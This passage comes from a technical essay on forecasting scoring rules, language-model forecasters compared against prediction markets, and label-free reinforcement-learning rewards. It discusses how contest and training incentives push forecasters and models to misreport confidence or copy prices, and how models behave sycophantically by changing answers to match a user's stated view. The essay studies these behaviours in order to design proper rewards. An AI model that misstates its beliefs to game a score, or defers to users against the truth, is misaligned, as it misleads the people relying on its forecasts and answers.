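Suppose nine contestants put B at 10% and the tenth believes it is 60% likely. If she reports 60%, her chance of winning is 16.5% if B is true and 6.5% if it is false, or 12.5% on average. If she reports 95%, the average falls to 11.3%. If she instead believed B was 30% likely, reporting 30% would give her an average chance of 10.4%. She therefore has a reason to report what she believes, but even a large advantage over the crowd raises her chance by only 2.5 percentage points from the 10% she would have by matching the others.

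For several events, the simplest version averages each contestant's chances of winning across the events, then draws one winner. Contestants do best by reporting their true beliefs, even if the events are related, and the most accurate forecaster has the best chance of winning. But with n contestants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% when there are 100.

Another version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, forecasters still have the best chance of winning when they report what they actually believe, and the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

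But it grows slowly. Frongillo and colleagues consider a perfect forecaster competing against people who are always certain and always wrong. With 100 contestants, she wins each lottery only 2% of the time and each of the others wins about 1% of the time, so some lucky contestant can easily stay ahead of her for many events.

Their formulas give a number of events that is enough to pick, with 90% probability, a winner whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best contestant's. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. With 100 contestants, about 410,000 events are enough for the lotteries. About 1,400 would be enough for choosing the top scorer if everyone reported honestly, but a prize for the top score gives contestants reasons to misreport their beliefs.

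Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of events needed by accepting approximate honesty. Their method also picks the winner at random, but it bases the odds on each contestant's total score and keeps any one event from changing those odds much. It penalizes forecasts that are far from what the contestant believes, and it needs about as few events as picking the top scorer would if every forecaster were honest.

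### Flaws in the platforms' own scores

Even without prizes, the way a platform combines a forecaster's scores over time can make a proper score improper. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on Good Judgment Open. The site averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores on a question and multiplies the result by the share of days they had an active forecast. If a question closes early, the remaining days don't count.

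Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and can't happen afterwards. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of the score, and the forecaster can safely say 0% for the other 50 weeks. The expected penalty for saying p in the first two weeks is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

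The expected score is lowest when p is about 74%, so someone who believes the chance is 10% does best by claiming that the event will probably happen. The score therefore encourages bold claims about events that are improbable by base rates. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the site's consensus started too high and fell over time, as it would if forecasters were following this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did so deliberately.

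Fixing the weight of every day in advance solves this. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 in either case, and the forecaster does best by stating 10%. Metaculus does this by scoring every day between an early close and the scheduled one as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and that its in-house platform for top forecasters used a proper score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still describes multiplying the relative score by a participation rate.

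Ranking people by their average score also encourages them to skip some questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question where the probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected score would be worse than 0.09. With relative scores, they should skip questions on which the crowd is already nearly right.

Adding up relative scores avoids this, but it can reward copying. Suppose half the crowd says 0% and half says 20%. Someone who copies the average forecast of 10% beats the crowd's average Brier score by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. Subtracting the score of the crowd's average forecast, instead of the average of its members' scores, would reduce this gain to zero. Metaculus subtracts the average of the scores, but it often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a tournament question to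 discourage copying.

Metaculus also divides its prize money among many forecasters, in proportion to the square of their total Peer scores. Sylvain explained in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the scores themselves would have given everyone a small amount. The previous system gave the top forecaster 41% of the money on average, and squaring the scores lowered that share to 21% when Metaculus applied the method to past tournaments.

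Squaring a forecaster's total score rewards variation when the total is small. For example, a forecaster might believe B has a 60% chance when the crowd gives it 10%. If the forecaster has no points from other questions, claiming 95% instead of 60% raises the expected square by 58%. With 1,000 points from other questions, the honest forecast has the higher expected square. This supports Metaculus's description of the system as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

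### Choosing models from a leaderboard

Choosing the top-ranked model is also a winner-take-all contest, so the same distortions may arise. This is an inference, because the studies above analyse forecasting contests in general and don't test how developers select language models.

Selection can favour recklessness even if no one tries to exploit the ranking. Frongillo and colleagues describe an event with a true probability of 50%, on which Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her probability is correct. If the three were versions of one model, a developer who kept only the winner would always discard the best one.

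Using more questions makes the developer less likely to keep a reckless version. Suppose the three versions give those same forecasts on 11 independent events, each with a 50% chance. Bob comes first if at least eight of the events happen, and Charlie does if at most three happen, so the developer keeps a reckless version 23% of the time. With 101 events, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. A developer who compares more versions, or versions that are closer in accuracy, needs more questions to tell skill from luck.

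Developers are most likely to distort forecasts deliberately when first place is worth much more than second and they can see their rivals' scores. They could then adjust a model's confidence to improve its chance of ranking first, as Landgraf did with his basketball forecasts. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less information on the leaderboards of machine-learning contests, because contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have more reason to distort their forecasts.

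The same problem can arise in training. Suppose a trainer samples several forecasts of an event, waits for the outcome, and trains the model to imitate only the best-scoring one. If the samples are 50%, 60% and 70%, the trainer keeps 70% when the event happens and 50% when it doesn't, and never keeps 60%, even if that is the true probability. Over many rounds, this would push the model's forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Reinforcing each forecast in proportion to its own proper score avoids this, because a forecast's reward no longer depends on how the others scored.

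## Language models that disagree with prediction markets

When a model disagrees with a prediction market, the gap between its forecast and the price measures how far it departs from the consensus, and the outcome later shows which was closer. Most models that researchers have tested this way were less accurate than the market overall. But they were right to disagree more often on some kinds of question than on others, and combining even a less accurate model's forecast with the price can produce a better forecast than the price alone.

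### When Claude differed from the price by 20 points

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated exchange where people trade with real money. Each model forecast each question at five points between the market's opening and its close, with and without web search at each point, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The researchers hid the market price from the models.

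The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so it is positive when the model beats the market. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, −0.068. It scored +0.167 just after markets opened and −0.829 just before they closed. Early prices may reflect the views of only a few traders, which leaves more public information for a model to add.

Claude differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 forecasts:

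| Market price | Large disagreements | Claude closer to the outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% (toss-up) | 68 | 80.9% | +0.476 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% (hard) | 52 | 65.4% | +0.166 |
| Below 10% or above 90% (near certain) | 81 | 19.8% | −0.720 |

The paper gives no success rate for the other 102, which had prices between these ranges. The running example, with B at 10%, falls just inside that group.

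Claude's dissents look reliable when the market price is near 50% but not when it is near 0% or 100%, partly because the price itself affects how often a dissent succeeds. Suppose events priced at 5% happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who differs from that price by more than 20 points must forecast above 25%, and will be closer to the outcome than the market only when the event happens. If prices are calibrated, anyone's large dissents from near-certain markets will succeed less than 10% of the time, while dissents on toss-ups will succeed 40–60% of the time.

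So Claude's 19.8% is about twice the maximum possible if prices were calibrated. Its dissents may have contained some information even there, but they moved too far from the price. If an event priced at 5% actually has a 20% chance, a forecast of 30% beats the price on average, but a forecast of 40% does worse than the price. On the hard markets, someone who always rated the favourite above its price would be closer to the outcome than the price 60–70% of the time, so 65.4% is weak evidence without the positive skill score.

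The samples are also smaller than they look, because one market can supply five forecasts. The 68 toss-up cases could come from as few as 14 markets, and the paper gives no margins of error. The skill scores aren't comparable between rows either, because the same extra error lowers the score about five times as much at a market price of 5% as at 50%. A calibrated price of 5% has an expected Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a price of 50%.

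### Newer models, and profit from exaggerated dissent

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts with the market prices at the time. It tested 18 model versions, counting each prompt for the same model separately. Five versions beat the market by more than chance would explain: two of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their average scores were only 0.003 to 0.008 better than the market's. The other 13 versions scored worse than the market.

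The researchers also examined whether larger disagreements with the market succeeded less often, using 12 mostly older models. For seven of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate fell from over 50% for small gaps to below 30% for gaps near 50 points. It stayed about the same for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which roughly matched the market's accuracy and made about nine in ten of their forecasts within 15 points of the price. A forecast can be 50 points above the price only if the price is 50% or lower, so if prices are calibrated, such a forecast succeeds at most half the time. Some decline is therefore unavoidable, which makes a steady success rate more impressive.

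A model can also profit from dissent that makes its forecasts less accurate. Gu and colleagues study a rule that buys more shares the further the model's probability p is from the price q. If it buys 2(p − q) shares of B at that price and B's true probability is c, the average profit is

2(p − q)(c − q) = [(q − c)² − (p − c)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the model's improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. If the price is 10%, the true probability is 30% and the model's forecast is 60%, its Brier score is on average 0.05 worse than the market's, but its average profit is 0.20. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still earned 16.8% in simulated trading.

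Simulated profit is therefore a poor training reward. If the price is fixed, the average profit keeps rising with the reported probability p whenever the model's credence c is above the price q, so a model with a credence of 0.3 in B would do best by claiming 100%. In Hanson's market, buying pushes up the price, and the extra cost exactly cancels this gain from disagreement, so the model again does best by reporting its actual credence.

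### Rewarding the outcome or the price

A developer can train a forecaster to get close to the eventual outcome or to the market price. In the running example, the two targets give these average penalties, where lower is better:

| Stated probability of B | Squared distance from the price | Brier score, credence 0.6 | Brier score, credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the price) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
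| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A model scored against the market price does best by predicting that price, and it earns nothing for being right when the market is wrong. If it is scored against the outcome instead, it does best by reporting its own credence, and subtracting the crowd's score would not change that. But a single outcome is a noisy signal. If the unpopular answer has a 60% chance of being right, then 40% of the time the reward will favour samples that agreed with the crowd. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between variance and bias, since prices give steadier feedback but include traders' errors.

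Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, favours the price. Levy first measured the effect of noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. For the noisy version, a program treated each answer as a probability, so 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. After training on 512 problems, a small Qwen model gave this share of correct answers:

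- Reward for closeness to the true answer: about 75%
- Reward for closeness to the random 0 or 100: about 65%
- Reward for correct formatting only: about 67.5%

In that time, the noisy reward was no better than one that ignored the answer. Levy then trained Qwen models on the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, another prediction market, with the price as the target. The smallest model averaged a log score of −0.42, compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Levy calculated these scores as if the price were the true probability, so a model that copied every price would have scored best. The result shows that the small model learned to predict prices, but not whether it could predict events.

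When Levy rewarded outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Those runs also used different questions and had the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, so the comparison was not controlled. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which other researchers had found to harm calibration. Levy says this weakens the results for outcome training.

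Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that whether outcomes or market prices are the better training target depends on how many similar questions there are. Suppose the market gives 10% to every event in a class that happens 30% of the time. As an estimate of that 30% rate, the price has a squared error of 0.04 however many questions there are, while the average of N outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/N. The average is therefore expected to be more accurate once there are six questions. If the price were 25%, it would take 85, and there are seldom that many closely similar elections or wars.

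They also describe ways to mix the targets. One counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If B happens, any forecast from 10% to 25% is correct, and a model that said 60% gets no credit. Another subtracts a penalty from the outcome reward for the forecast's distance from the price. If the penalty is the squared distance and has the same weight as the Brier score, a model with a credence of 60% does best by stating 35%. Both methods restrain well-founded dissent as much as reckless dissent.

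### A forecaster trained to search

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used outcomes as the target and hid the price. Their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up economic data. Filters removed material published after the forecast date. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score. The researchers trained the model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones, all with prices between 10% and 90%. These are the Brier scores:

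| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced at 30–70% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

Training on outcomes lowered the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The trained model did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost, but both did slightly worse than always predicting 50% and much worse than the market. Training therefore made the model's confidence more trustworthy, but its disagreements with the market were still not worth following.

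When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, the scores moved to between 0.186 and 0.215, and no model reliably beat the crowd. They otherwise hid the price because a test that shows it mostly measures how well a model copies it.

Afifi and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 conflict with those in *TimeSeek*. On questions priced at 30–70%, Claude beat the market in *TimeSeek* but lost to it in their study. This may be because the questions came from different exchanges, or because Claude often made more than a dozen searches in *TimeSeek* and at most three in their study. Leaked outcomes could also explain the conflict. *TimeSeek* filtered search results by date, while Afifi and colleagues also had another model check each result for information from after the forecast date. If an article that revealed the outcome got through, Claude would disagree with the market boldly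 and correctly, as it did on toss-ups in *TimeSeek*. Neither study shows how much each of these differences matters.

### How a less accurate forecaster can help

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question separately. A supervisor agent then runs more searches to resolve their disagreements, and a final step moves the probability further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The researchers tested the system on 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets.

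The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best weights were about one third for the system and two thirds for the market price. If B is priced at 10%, a 60% forecast from the system would therefore raise the combined forecast to about 27%.

The algebra shows why this works. If w is the weight on the model, the combined forecast's Brier score is

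w × (model's score) + (1 − w) × (market's score) − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the price. Disagreement lowers the combined score, which is good, and the model's extra error raises it. The best weight is

w = ½ × (1 − (model's score − market's score)/D).

Alur and colleagues' figures imply that D, the mean squared gap between the model's forecast and the market price, was about 0.044, which is a typical gap of about 21 points. The model's error exceeded the market's by 0.015, about a third of D, so the best weight for the model was about one third. The best weight would be one half for a model as accurate as the market, and zero for one whose extra error is as large as D. Afifi and colleagues' model had an extra error of 0.065, so combining it with the market price could improve on the price alone only if the typical gap between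 them was more than about 25 points.

A model that has learned to copy the market price has a D of zero and adds nothing to the price, however accurate the model is. Training a model to match the price therefore removes the differences that make it useful in a combination. Copies of one model also add little to one another, as in the market of ten agents with highly correlated errors. In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between the sizes of a model's errors and the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41, so combining their forecasts could help.

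The weights depend on the questions. On 76 market questions from an older benchmark, the AIA system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The best weight on the system was 0.87, and the combination scored 0.079, so adding the price did not help.

### Weighting dissent by its evidence

Two cases show why a disagreement's weight should not depend on its size alone. In April 2026, traders on Kalshi could bet on whether the US president would sign any executive orders from April 19 to 25. Gu and colleagues were running a trading agent based on Gemini 3, which had agreed with the market price of about 77% in eight forecasts. The agent then found that an order in the news dated from April 18, the day before the period began. It cut its probability of "yes" to 31% while "yes" still cost 66 cents, and bought "no". Five days later, "no" cost 99 cents.

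In the other case, Polymarket's price implied an 11% chance that President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. In Afifi and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 35% without seeing that price, and the meeting did not happen. Two of the model's three searches had returned nothing, and the filter had blocked a page it tried to read.

Luck could have made either forecast right or wrong. But Gemini had found a specific fact that explained why the price might be wrong, while Claude disagreed with the market after finding little recent evidence. A bonus for dissent would treat the two forecasts alike. A developer also can't measure the strength of evidence by counting searches. In *TimeSeek*, search improved every model's overall score, but it lowered GPT-5.2's skill on politics from −0.005 to −0.484.

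A developer could instead learn the weight from past dissent. This would mean grouping resolved questions by things known at the time, such as the price, the subject, the time left and whether the model had found a specific recent fact. Suppose that in one group the market said 10%, the model said 60%, and the event happened 25% of the time. The right weight on the model's dissent is then

(0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.3.

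If the events had happened 60% of the time, the weight would be 1, and if they had happened 10% of the time, it would be 0. The model could still train on outcomes with the price hidden, so it learns to do its own research. A later step could then combine its forecast with the price. Scoring that step on outcomes too would reward it for trusting the model's disagreement with the market only where such disagreement has been informative. *TimeSeek* proposes a similar system that would learn when to forecast, search or defer to the market, but does not test one.

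The record has to be long enough to separate skill from luck. If an honest forecaster's credence is c and the price is q, the average improvement in Brier score is (c − q)², but single results vary widely around it. For the expected improvement to be two standard errors above zero, the record needs about

16c(1 − c)/(c − q)²

independent questions. With B priced at 10%, that is about 15 questions at a credence of 0.6, 84 at 0.3 and 816 at 0.15. Trading profits can be even less reliable as a record. Gu and colleagues' agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, a return of 80%, but without its three best and three worst trades the return was 24%.

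## Rewards without an answer key: agreement and surprise

A developer can learn how far to trust a forecaster's dissent by checking forecasts against what happens. When a question never resolves or nobody can check the answers, a trainer can still compute a reward by comparing answers with each other. Majority-vote training rewards the answer a model gives most often, which tends to eliminate correct minority answers. Peer prediction can instead reward an answer for being more common than the respondents expected, so a minority answer can receive a higher reward than a majority one. Both methods require the trainer to assume some link between the pattern of answers and the truth.

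### Training on the majority vote

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, in 2025. It trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without an answer key:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question, often 64.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model with GRPO and repeat.

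Training on the majority vote often raises accuracy. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 36.3% to 42.3%. If the correct answer makes up 60% of a model's samples, this training can raise that share to nearly 100%, which helps anyone who asks only once.

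Most of the rewards can be right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose 6 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 3 are correct, and the other 23 are scattered across other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 6 wrong samples instead of the 3 correct ones, but it correctly gives the other 23 no reward, so 23 of the 32 rewards are right.

The method does the most harm when errors are concentrated. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 contain other errors. GRPO then gives each of the 18 an advantage of 0.88 and each correct sample −1.13. With an answer key, each correct sample would get 1.48.

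### How a correct minority answer disappears

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. B is correct, and the model gives it in 45% of its samples. In a vote among 64 samples, B wins about one time in five. Training reinforces B after those wins and A the rest of the time, so B's share tends to fall. At 30%, B wins less than one time in a thousand, and nearly every update lowers its share further. Eventually B stops appearing. All the samples then match the winning answer, so every advantage is zero and training can't bring B back.

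Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the early period of training when the correct answer still wins some votes. They tracked individual problems as three models trained. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or getting worse at, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from nearly 58% at the start to almost none in the final third of training.

They also measured the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls once one dominates. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's samples were correct when its flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after the rate collapsed. Developers can compute the flip rate without an answer key, so they can use it as a warning.

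Before training, the three models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems across the two benchmarks. After training, they were worse at 21.6% and had learned only 0.7% from scratch. The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama got worse at more than half the problems (the paper gives both 53.8% and 60.2%), Qwen2.5-7B at 13.8% and Qwen3-4B at 0.8%. Llama's overall accuracy on that benchmark still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses.

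Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are largely an illusion of learning seems too harsh, because a model that used to solve a problem half the time and now always solves it has become more useful. Their comparison of 21.6% with 0.7% leaves out that kind of gain. But their results are discouraging for anyone who wants a model to find correct answers that differ from its own majority answer.

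The majority answer among the model's samples may differ from the one most people give. In the running example, training on the vote pushes the model towards the unpopular answer B if it gives B in 60% of its samples, and towards A if it gives B in 30%. An answer key would reinforce B on the questions where B is right, but the model can't learn from the vote which questions those are.

### Protecting minorities without labels

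Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the winning answer keeps changing. During that period, it also gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Finally, it skips many updates on questions where the model's answers once varied but are now nearly always the same.

Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 42.3% with plain TTRL to 45.5%, and Llama's rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the method rewards wrong losing answers as readily as correct ones, and it doesn't protect an answer with only 10% of the votes.

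*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote with a measure of how well the samples support each other. It links two samples only if they give the same answer. The link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model assigned high probability to the words in both. CoRE starts with equal weight on every sample and repeatedly moves weight towards those with the strongest support, until one group of samples dominates. That group's answer becomes the label.

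A larger group starts with more total weight, so a minority needs stronger links to win. Let n correct samples have links of strength c, and let a larger group of m wrong samples have links of strength w. Leaving aside differences in the model's confidence, the correct group wins only if

c > w × (m − 1)/(n − 1).

With 8 correct samples against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links must be 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. But the model was usually more confident in its correct samples. Mehrish and Vascon calculate that the typical difference in confidence lowers the required ratio to about 0.95, so equally similar reasoning would be enough. With 6 correct samples against 58 wrong ones, about the proportions of the running example, the required ratio would still be 3.3 after the same adjustment.

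The experiments covered seven models on several benchmarks, for a total of 42 combinations, with results averaged over three runs each. CoRE raised accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for the majority vote. Its largest advantage over the vote was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence, without any links between samples, beat the vote by twice as much there. CoRE's largest loss to the vote was 4.6 points, for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, although the vote's score there varied a lot between runs.

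CoRE was more consistently useful on the harder problems from the MATH collection, where it beat the confidence-weighted vote in 13 of 14 comparisons. CoRE depends on the model being more confident when it is right. A model can also state a popular misconception confidently and in consistent wording, and CoRE would then strengthen that misconception.

### A judge trained on wrong majorities

TRUER uses a small answer key to correct the votes on other questions. Shen and colleagues first train a judge on questions with known answers, such as 130 problems set aside from MATH-500. They then freeze the judge and use it while training another model on questions without known answers:

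1. Find the most common answer and show the judge one solution that reaches it.
2. If the judge accepts the solution, reward that answer.
3. If the judge rejects it, show it a solution that reaches the second most common answer, and reward that answer if the judge accepts.
4. Otherwise reward nothing.

In the example with 18 wrong samples and 10 correct ones, a good judge would reject the majority and accept the minority, so the correct samples would get their advantage of 1.48 after all.

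TRUER raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model, judge and test. The table compares it with training on the majority vote and on the real answers:

| Model and test | Measure | Majority vote | TRUER | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | Accuracy of one sample (average of three runs) | 55.4% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | At least one of 32 samples correct | 67.0% | 86.0% | 91.6% |
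| Llama 3.1 8B, AMC 2023 | At least one of 32 samples correct | 50.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

Training Llama on the vote eliminated many correct answers. For half the AMC problems, none of the trained model's 32 samples was correct, compared with 5% of problems after training on an answer key.

The judge's training could encourage contrarianism. To make the judge good at spotting wrong majorities and correct minorities, Shen and colleagues gave these cases extra weight. In the MATH-500 training pool, 21% of the majority solutions were wrong and 10% of the minority solutions were correct. The weighting effectively raised both figures to 75%. A judge that could tell which answers were popular might therefore learn to distrust them for that reason alone.

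Shen and colleagues limit this risk by not telling the judge how many votes an answer received and by letting it consider the second answer only after it has rejected the first. On the same 92,160 responses, the judge rewarded 73.1% fewer wrong answers than the majority vote did, but it denied rewards to correct answers more often. Total reward errors fell from 5,100 to 3,365.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

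Peer prediction began as a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can verify, such as opinions about a film. The psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. It asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then calculates a two-part score.

The *information score* for answering k is

ln(x_k / y_k),

where x_k is the share of respondents who answered k and y_k is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. Suppose 10% of respondents answer B and everyone predicted 5%. Answering B then earns ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. Answering A earns ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05. So B earns more, although nine in ten people answered A. If everyone had predicted 20% for B, the same minority would have lost 0.69. Being rare is not enough, because B also has to be more common than expected.

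The *prediction score* is

Σ x_k ln(p_k / x_k),

where p_k is the respondent's own prediction for answer k. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Here everyone loses 0.02. When the two parts have equal weight, the scores of all respondents add up to zero.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions tell them something about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 10% or 30% of a large population favours B, and that both are equally likely. Someone who favours B has a reason to think B is more popular, and expects a share of 25%. Someone who favours A expects 19%. If everyone else is honest, the average information scores are:

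| Real opinion | Answers A | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.07 | 0.12 |

People who favour B think that others underestimate its popularity, so they expect to gain by saying B. They would lose 0.19 by switching to the majority answer. But the calculation concerns only what people believe, so B may still be false.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec later used the same comparison to look for the correct answer. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer whose actual share of responses most exceeds the share that respondents predicted. It relies on people who know the right answer being better at predicting other people's mistakes.

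Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) put such a case to an audience in their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They ask how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls around a circle of radius 3 and returns to where it started, and then what a random person in the room would most likely answer. Many people say 3, the ratio of the circumferences. The answer is 4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. The average prediction of how many people will say 4 will therefore tend to be too low.

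Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested the rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, but "no" was more common than people had predicted, so the rule gave the correct answer.

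The rule can also pick a silly answer. If 2% of people say the earth is flat and everyone predicted 1%, it picks "flat." The Bayesian Truth Serum would give the flat-earthers 0.69, the same score it gave the 10% who answered B. A higher share than predicted is good evidence for an answer only if something about the question, such as a tempting mistake, would make people underestimate how many others are well informed, rather than how many are mistaken.

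### Using the serum to train a language model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy at Cornell University used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026). Their data were 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement that pushes the model towards an answer. In one, the user says, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital", before asking whether the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw.

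The training used 800 of the questions and worked like this:

1. The model, SmolLM3-3B, sees a question with the user's statement and writes 64 responses.
2. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true".
3. The trainer treats the 64 responses as the respondents and calculates a Bayesian Truth Serum score for each.
4. GRPO uses the scores as rewards. The correct answer plays no part.

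On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's statement was added fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Training on the correct answers with GRPO gave similar results.

The large effect did not hold across four other small models that Mytsyk and colleagues trained with the same method. Phi-3 improved, but they had to choose its checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers, because further training made it give the same answer whether or not the statement was there. Llama, Qwen and Gemma changed their answers slightly more often than before under the ordinary prompt, but the increases could be due to chance. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the gain was statistically significant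 for three.

Training directly on correct answers paired with synthetic user opinions was simpler and worked slightly better. It cut the share of changed answers to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points, with about one eightieth of the computation. The serum is therefore useful mainly when nobody has the correct answers.

Mytsyk and colleagues did not test whether the model still accepts a user's correction when the user is right, so their results can't rule out overcorrection. In all six sample items they print, the user is wrong. Their main measure counts every changed answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

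### Which part of the reward worked

The researchers also trained SmolLM3-3B with parts of the score, with different weights, and with other peer-prediction rewards. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's statement | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
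| Information score counted twice | −14 | +12 |
| Prediction score counted twice | −21 | +16 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust version with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |

The Peer Truth Serum requires no predictions. It rewards an answer only if it matches another response, and the reward is 1 divided by that answer's share of the model's past responses to the question. If A's past share is 90% and B's is 10%, the reward for a match is 1.11 on A and 10 on B. If the next response still has a 10% chance of being B, the average reward is 1 for both answers. If that chance is 20%, the average is 0.89 for A and 2 for B. So, unlike a simple bonus for rarity, this reward favours B only if B is more common now than it was in the past responses.

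The two robust versions failed. They also reward matching another response, but they don't give a larger reward when the shared answer is rare. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. In theory, the robust versions have stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups, so those guarantees don't explain which rewards worked.

The evidence for the conjecture is weak, partly because the researchers ran each experiment only once. The robust versions score each response against only two others, so their rewards are noisier, and noise alone might explain why they failed. The prediction score also reduced sycophancy on its own, although it doesn't depend on which answer the response gives and so can't reward rare answers more. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected,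 and they suggest that this may have helped.

The running example shows why removing the prediction score might be dangerous. The model was prompted to predict what percentage of *people* would give an answer, but the reward compared its prediction with the *model's* samples. Suppose the model gives B in 30% of its samples and correctly predicts that 10% of people would. The information score is then ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, for B and −0.25 for A. Training would push the model towards B even though it assigns A a higher probability, just as dividing the reward by the crowd's share did.

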